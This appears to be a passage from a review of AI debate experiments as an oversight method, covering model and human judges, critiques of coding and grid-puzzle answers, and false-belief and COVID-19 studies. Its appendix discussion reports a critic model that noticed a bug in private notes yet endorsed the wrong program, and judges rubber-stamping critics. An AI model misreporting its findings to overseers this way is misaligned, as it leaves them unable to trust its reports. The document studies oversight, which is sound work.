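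One apparent remedy is to let the judge check a few claims against the hidden text. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, and produced 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or an older one with 8 billion parameters, read the debate. It could then ask another model, a limited number of times, whether the description supported a particular claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

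| Checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, larger judge | Wrong verdicts, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. A single check increased the larger judge's mistakes from 6 to 28. The smaller judge also made more mistakes after one check, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could make 20 checks, but the researcher tried this on only 39 debates.

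The researcher read the debates that judges had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60 per cent of these cases with the larger judge, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the model answering the question said "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The judge took the "no" as evidence against the honest debater.

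The other cause accounted for about 80 per cent of the cases with the smaller judge. That judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better argument. The researcher considers the first problem mostly a flaw in the experiment's design and expects the second to become less common as judges improve, but notes that people make both kinds of mistake too.

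A perfect reasoner could never do worse with an optional check, because it could ignore the result. The judges did worse because they checked the wrong claims or read too much into the replies. They also checked claims after the debate had ended, so the honest debater couldn't explain that a confirmed statement was irrelevant. With verified quotations, the debaters, who know the text, choose what to verify. A debater can still quote something true but irrelevant, though the opponent can object if the debate has further rounds.

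The experiment is less informative about how much debate itself helped. The larger judge was right 98 per cent of the time without checks or verified quotations, but the researcher didn't test how often it would have been right without a debate. Some of the right answers may simply have sounded more plausible than the wrong ones.

### Answers and confidence alone

None of these experiments tested a judge who saw only the debaters' answers and stated confidence. In all six procedures that Kenton's group compared in 2024, the judge either answered alone or read arguments. This omission matters little when researchers assign the sides, because the answers and stated confidence of debaters trying to win would not help the judge.

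The omission matters more when speakers can choose which answer to defend, because their choice then gives the judge information. In open debate, for example, the judge might do well by noting which answer the first debater chose and ignoring the arguments.

Honest answers might even have produced higher scores than the debates did. In Khan's experiment, a model judge with the full story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, while one that read a debate instead was right 76 per cent of the time. If the first judge had honestly reported its answers and the second had copied them, the second would also have been right 92.5 per cent of the time. The debates were useful because the second judge had no guarantee that such reports would be honest.

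An experiment could test this by showing one group of judges only the speakers' answers and confidence values, a second group those plus the verified quotations, and a third group the full arguments. It would need to run both before and after the speakers are trained to win, since training could make their answers and confidence values less honest even though the software still checks every quotation against the text.

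## A single critique of a visible answer

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did little for judges who could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this again in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, with newer models and a simpler setup. One model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether the answer is right and why, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether to accept it. Adding the critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three of the five model pairs they tested and had no measurable effect in the other two.

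An earlier attempt by Elasky and Nakasako had mostly failed. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the debaters' answers. Flawed questions were part of the problem. An automated review later flagged 57 per cent of one set of 1,140 programming tasks for problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. When the tests were faulty, a critic could truthfully say that a sound program would fail them. The new experiment used tasks with fewer such problems.

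### The set-up

The proposer and the critic are copies of one model, and the judge is a weaker model from the same family. The coding problems come from programming competitions, and a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic problems are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which give a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer.

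| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's model solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% |

The critic reads the proposer's answer and decides after reasoning whether to agree, so its verdict is informative. In a full debate, the two then exchange rebuttals written at the same time. The models had no training for these roles, and under their instructions both could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed.

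Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with three shorter or one-sided formats. In the first, the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening critique but no rebuttals. In the second, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. In the third, the judge saw only the answer. The researchers reused the same answers in nearly every comparison, so differences in the judge's score mostly come from what it read after the answer.

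### Why the score is macro-F1

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could be fairly accurate by approving everything. For example, a judge who approved every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8 per cent of the time without catching any mistakes.

Macro-F1 penalises this. Take the right answers first. Precision is the share of the judge's approvals that went to right answers, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge approved. F1 combines them as

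F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same calculation for wrong answers uses the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The judge who approves everything has a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1 on right answers, which gives an F1 of 0.756. That judge scores 0 on wrong answers, so the macro-F1 is 0.378.

In the replies to the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90 per cent at random scores 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve, so the measure might make debate look better than it is.

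Elasky and colleagues checked whether differences in the judge's approval rate explained the gain for the larger Qwen pair. Its judge approved 79.0 per cent of answers after debate and 86.4 per cent after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in approval explains about one point of the 14-point gain. In the three successful pairs, debate also raised plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points over consultancy. The average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, which guessing can't inflate, rose by 13 to 14 points.

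### What the critique changed

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format.

| Pair, named by its critic | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

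Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairs. In the last two, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of about three points with gpt-oss or five with the smaller Qwen pair.

The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own answer and to trace the program independently. When they removed these instructions and two similar passages, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score after debate hardly moved. That left a gain of 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The original instructions had led the judge to reject too many good programs when it had no critic.

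Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge approved a wrong answer on 16.0 per cent of tasks after consultancy and 8.7 per cent after debate. The rate fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent with Gemini and from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent with Opus. Rejections of right answers were below 4 per cent in both formats.

With Opus, though, the critique mainly led the judge to accept right answers it would otherwise have rejected, which is not what the comparison with consultancy suggests. The Opus judge, which could solve few of the puzzles itself, rejected a right answer on 21.0 per cent of puzzles when it saw the answer alone. One critique cut this to 0.8 per cent, but wrong approvals rose from 16.0 to 19.2 per cent.

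In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94 to 99 per cent of tasks. With Opus, a single critique cost about half as much per task as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to models not trained to debate, since training might teach debaters to make better use of later turns.

In the competition mathematics experiments added in June 2026, debate beat consultancy in two more pairs. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw the answer alone, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence. A critique did help the larger Qwen judge, which scored 0.641 with the answer alone and 0.709 with the critique. With the smaller Qwen pair, one critique did no better than the answer alone, and full debate did worse than either.

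### A better critic and a judge who checks

All five critics came from models that were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. The models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but could tell right answers from wrong ones 76 to 91 per cent of the time. This advantage alone was evidently not enough to help the judge, because the critics in the two pairs that gained nothing also had it.

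Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that did separate the pairs. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone. The critic in the smaller Qwen pair outscored its judge by less than one point of macro-F1, and the gpt-oss critic scored lower than its judge.

A critique helped less when the judge was stronger. The researchers replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that served as critic. The judge's score on the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score with a critique stayed at about 0.847. The benefit of the critique therefore fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. When a second consultant replaced the critic, and each consultant independently wrote and defended its own answer, the judge did no better than with one consultant in the larger Qwen pair and did worse in the smaller pair.

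The second condition concerns how the judge uses the critique. The judge can check the critic's claim, for example by tracing the program on the input that supposedly makes it fail, or it can treat the claim as testimony, weighing it against the proposer's word and summarising who said what. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Pair, named by its critic | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
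|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the gpt-oss pair, the judge's checking fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one. The judge seems to have stopped working on the problem once another model gave an opinion. This kind of shortcut was involved in 94 per cent of the judge's errors after debate, up from 74 per cent after consultancy.

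These percentages come from labels that Claude Opus gave to samples of the judges' written reasoning. No person checked how reliable the labels were, and each figure for the code pairs is based on only 51 to 89 verdicts. A drop from 82 to 16 per cent is still too large to be sampling error. But the labels describe a judge's written reasoning, and that reasoning can include a check that didn't affect the verdict.

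Both conditions also held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The judge's gain might depend only on how good the critic is, not on how much the judge checks.

### What happened in the transcripts

One of the coding problems involves trees, which are sets of points joined by branches that spread from a single root. Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything that branches from it. The total is smallest for a star, in which all the other points connect directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, so the total is 2n − 1.

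The proposer's program reported failure only for totals below n, so it accepted some impossible totals. For three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but when the input specified a total of 3, the program output "Yes" and a star whose total was 5.

A judge who saw only the program approved it after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. After a debate, the judge worked out the bound of 2n − 1, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected it because the output of 3, 1 and 1 added up to 5 instead of 3. The judge did not need to know how to write a correct program to see this error.

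Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying an objection that the judge could check. But in the full transcript in their appendix, the critic's official verdict was that the program was correct. Its first rebuttal begins with what look like private working notes, in which it worked out the bound, noticed that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2, and decided to defend its verdict anyway because its instructions told it never to back down. The notes were apparently visible to the others, since the proposer dismissed "boundary condition concerns" in its next speech. The judge marked both the program and the critic wrong.

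Something similar happened in the logic example. The proposer had to extend a small grid into a larger one, and its answer contained the original grid twice. The critic noticed the second copy, decided it proved nothing, and endorsed the answer. The judge went back to the five worked examples, concluded that the original grid appeared only once in each, and rejected the answer, which was wrong in 165 of its 400 cells.

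Both judges would have been wrong if they had copied the critic's verdict. They decided correctly by following up something the critic had mentioned and dropped. These are good examples of a judge using the critique's content rather than its verdict, though not of an honest critic winning an argument.

The example of failure also differs from its description. It comes from the gpt-oss pair and concerns a program that should count how many grid points to block in order to seal off a disc of radius n. Elasky and colleagues write that the critic correctly pointed out an error at n = 0 and that the judge dismissed it by inventing a special case. But the program in the appendix contains that special case and handles n = 0 correctly, so the critic misread the code and the judge was right to reject its objection.

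The program was still wrong. For n = 4 it prints 16, but the correct count is 20. Neither the critic nor the judge tried this input. The judge tested one value beyond the official samples and n = 0, but it took the expected output from the proposer's own formula, so the program was bound to pass. The judge erred by accepting the proposer's account of the right output, not by ignoring a sound objection.

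These discrepancies are a reason for some caution about the verification rates, because the same automated review produced both those rates and the appendix's paraphrases of the transcripts. They don't affect the accuracy figures, which come from hidden tests and known solutions.

### Would the bare verdict have been enough?

In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within about 3 points of the critic's. We would expect this whether the critic's reasons convinced the judge or the judge skipped them and copied the critic's "agree" or "disagree". The published error rates allow a comparison in plain accuracy.

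| Pair, named by its critic | Judge, answer alone | Critic's own verdict | Judge, with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

The judge and the critic also made each kind of error at similar rates. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic endorsed a wrong program on 7.2 per cent of tasks and rejected a right one on 3.5 per cent. The judge who read its critique made these errors on 7.9 and 3.4 per cent of tasks. The experiment with the stronger judge is also consistent with the judge copying the critic. If the judge were adding its own checking to the critique, a better model in that role should have scored higher, but the score barely changed. However, the new judge was the same model as the critic,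 so it may have made the same mistakes independently.

In their June update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", despite its instructions to verify. They based this on how much worse the judge did when the critic was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 with gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 with the smaller Qwen pair.

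Those figures show heavy reliance on the critic but not pure copying, which would give a score of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge corrected many of the critic's mistakes but also overruled some of its correct verdicts, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of the fall from 0.875 to 0.466 may not come from the critic's influence, since problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

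The judge sometimes departs from the critic, but this doesn't show that the critic's reasons helped, because the judge could have combined its own opinion with the critic's verdict and ignored the reasons. Suppose the judge had known that the critic was right 89 per cent of the time and that its own unaided answers were right 78 per cent of the time. It would have done best to side with the critic whenever they disagreed, which would have made it right 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it was after reading the critique.

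The experiment has no condition designed to separate these possibilities. The appendices test a second consultant, a stronger judge and different instructions, but not a judge who sees the answer and the critic's verdict without its reasons. The gpt-oss pair may have created this condition by accident. In its one published transcript, the critic's opening is only the word "DISAGREE". If its other openings were as brief, the single-critique format gave that judge a verdict with nothing to check, which might help to explain why checking fell furthest for this pair. The judge scored slightly lower with the critique than with the answer alone. But this critic was less accurate than its judge, so the result is weak evidence about how a good critic's verdict, given without reasons, would affect a judge.

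A proper control would show the judges in the three successful pairs only the answer and the critic's verdict, "agree" or "disagree". If the Gemini judge still reached about 91 per cent, the critique's reasons would have added nothing to its accuracy. If it stayed near 76 per cent, the reasons would account for almost all of the gain. A result in between is perhaps most likely, because the judge had no record of the critic's past verdicts and might not have accepted a new one without reasons.

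Cases where the critic is wrong would be especially informative. A judge who sees a false objection in full should reject it more often than one who sees only "disagree" if reasons help the judge to check, and less often if they merely persuade. GPT-4o rejected wrong answers less often when Hao and colleagues added false explanations to them, which fits the second possibility. One critic in the Qwen pair made a false objection of this kind when it traced a correct program, left out a step, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. A judge could catch the mistake by repeating the trace, but one who only read it would see what looked like a detailed demonstration of a bug.

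### Caution from the researchers and their readers

The main experiment had only five pairs, so Elasky and colleagues present the gap between critic and judge as a good explanation of their own results rather than an established law. They recommend measuring the gap on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate for similar questions, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything. All the judges were models, and people may respond differently to a critic. A computer could also score the answers to these tasks, whereas the researchers are ultimately interested in work such as research proposals, where a critic's objection may be much harder to check.

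The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also argued that this setup was "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help, rather than adversarial debate. The critic had no side to defend and had not been trained to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was non-adversarial, and said they wanted to train models under both cooperative and competitive rules. This matters for the missing control, because copying the critic's verdict would no longer work if the critic had learned to disagree whenever disagreement was rewarded.

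Another reader pointed out that every critic came from the same family as its judge. Such models might understand one another's arguments unusually well, but they might also overlook the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test critics from other families. A judge would have more to learn from a critic that made different mistakes from its own, even if that critic was no more accurate overall.

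## Human judges who start with a mistaken belief

All the judges in Elasky's experiments were models. People may respond differently, partly because they already hold opinions, and a persuasive debater could exploit false ones. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 by having 507 people judge questions on which about half of them started with a false general belief.

The researchers wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each subject they also wrote a true general belief and a false one, such as the belief that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Each question offered two more specific statements, and the false one fitted the false belief. For example, one question offered the statements that the United States banned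 supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who holds the false belief will naturally choose the second.

Participants chose a general belief, then a specific statement, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with one copy assigned to each statement, and answered again. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Another group had consultancy instead, with a single copy of the same model.

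The debaters had no source to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so participants could check a claim only against what they already knew. In the debate about American policy, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can tell which debater is right.

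### One judge, before and after

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence | 57, then 73 | 58, then 68 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and the small fall after consultancy was not. But the debate group started ten points lower, which made a gain easier. On a question with two answers, people who are right only 41 per cent of the time would improve by tossing a coin. If the consultancy group had started at 41.3 per cent and changed their minds at the rates in the table, they would have finished at about 47 per cent, an apparent gain of six points even though the adviser had taught them nothing.

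The starting points don't explain the whole difference, though. If the debate group had started at 51.3 per cent and changed their minds at the rates in the table, they would have finished at about 63 per cent. Debate's advantage came from people who began with the right answer, who abandoned it only 11 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 44 per cent after consultancy. People who began with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after either. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent, whereas in a debate one side always defends the judge's initial answer.

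Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The final scores differ by nine points, but the groups are small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The lower rate at which judges abandoned right answers is much stronger evidence that the two procedures differ.

The score of 57.6 per cent may also be no better than chance, because the interval around it runs from 48 to 68 per cent. Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, and the interval around the final score is 53 to 64 per cent. So people did learn something from the debates, but the gain was about 10 points rather than 16, and they were still wrong about two times in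 five.

### People with the false general belief

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among people with the false general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among people with the true one. People with the false belief gained more because more of them started with a wrong specific answer. Those who started with a wrong answer corrected it at nearly the same rate whichever general belief they held (13 of 36 with the false belief and 6 of 18 with the true one).

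The false belief therefore didn't stop people from learning from a debate, at least on subjects where they had little attachment to that belief. But it still left them less accurate than random guessing after the debate in every version of the experiment.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the score was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction.

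Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy after consultancy, since it rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly. It was a better guide after a debate. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA's publications, and no specialist checked them. Some are disputable, such as the supposedly true belief that 3D printing can already produce human organs.

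### Voting after the debate

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges would do better than one. Using their existing data, they sorted 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read about the same question. They then calculated how each group would have voted, with and without weighting votes by confidence.

| Decision of three judges | Before the debate | After the debate |
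|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Majority vote, most members with the true general belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Majority vote, most members with the false general belief | 19.4% | 41.7% |

The accuracy of both kinds of vote rose by 19.4 points, compared with about 13 points for the individuals in the same groups, so most of the improvement came from reading the debates. Voting enlarged it because a majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 48.5 per cent of the time, their majority is right 47.8 per cent of the time. If each is right 58.6 per cent of the time, their majority is right 62.8 per cent of the time. A gain of 10 points for each judge becomes a gain of 15 for the group, although at the higher level of accuracy voting itself adds only about four points.

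This suggests holding the debate before the vote. Before the debate, a vote would have been less reliable than a coin flip, since too many judges leaned towards the wrong answer. After reading the arguments, each judge leaned slightly towards the right one, so combining their separate votes could improve accuracy. However, the last line of the table shows that when most of a group shared the false general belief, the majority was still wrong more often than not. Developers who use panels of judges would therefore need to choose people whose mistakes differ.

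The confidence-weighted vote scored highest in the human experiments, but it led the simple majority by 2 of the 72 groups. It had the same lead before anyone read a debate.

### Discussion after the debate

In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then joined an online chat with other judges. A coordinator posted neutral prompts and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the debate and was 62.2 per cent after the chat. During the chat, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

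Discussion helped far more on the puzzle about Linda, where one person could show the others why they were wrong. Here the judges had usually read the same arguments and could not look anything up, so they had little to tell one another beyond which debater they found convincing.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting brings the largest gains of any procedure with several judges. This is true if the gain is measured from each group's own starting point, but final accuracy was almost the same, at 62.5 per cent for the majority vote and 62.2 per cent for people who had discussed the debate. The first figure also counts group decisions, while the second counts individual answers. A fairer test would compare the same groups' votes before and after discussion. The experiment does show that discussion took extra time and made people more confident without making them more accurate.

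A last group of 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and were not told that the models were AI. Their accuracy was 50.5 per cent at the start, 54.3 per cent after the debate and 57.1 per cent after the discussion. None of these changes was statistically significant.

### Model judges on the same questions

When models judged the same debates, the results were much less consistent. The models usually knew the answers to the questions, which most people did not find familiar. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which they told the judge to answer from the point of view of someone with a given general belief, either true or false. The table shows accuracy without an assigned belief and with a false one.

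| Judge | No assigned belief, before | After debate | False belief, before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 17.5% |

When judges were not assigned a belief, debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2 and significantly reduced it only for Gemma, a small open model. As in the earlier experiments where nothing was hidden from the judge, most of these judges already had nearly everything a debate could supply. Debate therefore had few wrong answers to correct, and it gave judges many well-written reasons to abandon right ones.

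The columns for a false belief are harder to interpret. The instructions required the judge to ignore its general knowledge and rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps to the false answer may be following the first instruction rather than failing to see the better argument. People in the experiment really held their beliefs, so a model keeping to a false answer is not equivalent to a person doing so.

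The content of the arguments seems to have had very little effect on the verdicts of some of the smaller models. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in the version with assigned beliefs.

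### Panels of models

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven models and assigned either the true or the false belief to a majority of one (two of three, or four of seven). In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, voting after the debate brought no significant gain, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The copies had the same knowledge and often the same assigned belief, so additional votes added little.

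Making three copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered accuracy. Before this discussion, the majority was right in 49.0 per cent of the 386 panels, but the agreed answer was right in only 44.0 per cent, a fall of 19 panels. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the about 16 panels that never agreed as wrong.

The changes in individual judges' answers are better evidence of conformity, and they show that discussion in panels like these mostly spreads the majority's existing view. When the panel did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched sides 25 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When it did have to agree, minority judges switched 54 per cent of the time and majority judges 5 per cent. Minority judges gave way somewhat more often when they had the right answer than when they had the wrong one, though that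 difference could be due to chance.

In mixed panels, where the seven judges came from several models and had varied demographic profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, whereas in panels of seven Claude copies it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. In the mixed panels, it was the judges defending the wrong answer who gave way more often. A possible explanation, simpler than the variety of viewpoints, is that some judges knew the facts and told the others. Judges with a false belief in the mixed panels were the least likely to stick to it even before the debate, which is why some may have known the facts. The mixed panels had been right 61.3 per cent of the time before the debate, so the net gain over the whole procedure was three points. Nobody tested a vote in mixed panels.

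### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject people feel strongly about. From 650 candidates they recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had labelled each claim true or false from journal articles.

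Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds and could cite reference sources. The judge could question either copy after each round. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4%, then 60.0% | 63.2%, then 70.1% |
| Accepting the consensus | 63.4%, then 55.9% | 64.2%, then 71.1% |
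| Sceptical | 59.3%, then 64.3% | 62.0%, then 69.0% |

Here the researchers did compare debate with consultancy directly, and debate finished 10 points ahead (p < 0.01). They describe the benefit as largest for people who accepted the consensus, for whom debate led by 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. But debate itself raised both groups by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made people who accepted the consensus less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in a further analysis that allowed for each person judging several claims.

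As in the experiment with unfamiliar subjects, debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. People who accepted the consensus switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 per cent of both debate and consultancy sessions. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions and 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions.

The consultancy results also show that judges gave some weight to the quality of a case even when they heard only one side. Judges who were wrong changed sides 75 per cent of the time when a consultant with the right verdict contradicted them, compared with 51 per cent for judges who were right and heard from a consultant with the wrong verdict.

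Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone with no information who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debate, scoring 0.231, and worse after consultancy, scoring 0.335. In both cases they were most overconfident when they were more than 80 per cent sure.

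The published version adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects. Debate's overall lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 per cent, so its lead on climate claims was presumably smaller.

In this study, GPT-4o as a judge was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time when its instructions described one of the human participants, including that person's views on COVID-19, and the debaters also had the description. Assigning beliefs did not help in the later experiment, and Carro and colleagues think this may be because the assigned belief so strongly overrode the model's own knowledge.

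### Comparing the two studies

The COVID-19 study gives better evidence that debate beats consultancy, because it has more judgments, similar starting points and a direct test. It is less informative about mistaken beliefs. Sceptics began only two points less accurate than people who accepted the consensus, so their general views hardly affected how well they judged these claims. The study of unfamiliar subjects is a better test of whether debate can correct the results of a false belief, because the general belief made a difference of about 40 points to the debate group's first answers. In that study, debate corrected roughly one wrong answer in three.

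Sources may matter too. The GPT-4o debaters could cite evidence and answer questions, while the Claude debaters relied on memory and wrote for judges who asked no questions. Yet the GPT-4o debaters didn't improve judges' accuracy any more than the Claude debaters did. The judges, questions and debaters all differed, so this doesn't show that citations are useless, but it does mean that people can learn something from claims they can't look up. Neither set of debaters was trained to win, and debaters with that training might invent more convincing false claims.

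Neither study included judges who saw the debaters' verdicts without their arguments. When sides were assigned, the verdicts could not have helped, so the gains must have come from what the debaters wrote or from judges thinking again while they read. Only a comparison with a group that reconsidered without a debate could rule out the second explanation.

Verdicts that the models chose freely might have helped people more than the debates did, as long as the verdicts were honest. When they were not assigned a belief, the five larger models judging the unfamiliar subjects were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time before reading any debate, while people who read arguments were right 58.6 per cent of the time. Elasky and Nakasako tested freely chosen answers without arguments on model judges, but neither of these studies did so with people.

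## Arguments broken into steps, and disagreements traced to their source

The people in these studies read ordinary prose and had to work out for themselves which claims mattered. Some designs have stricter rules about what each debater must supply. In the earlier example about primes, Bob had to split his wrong count into smaller counts until only the number 91 was in dispute. This works because Alice can count the primes in each range. Otherwise, she wouldn't know which of Bob's smaller counts to dispute.

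### Flaws that neither debater can find

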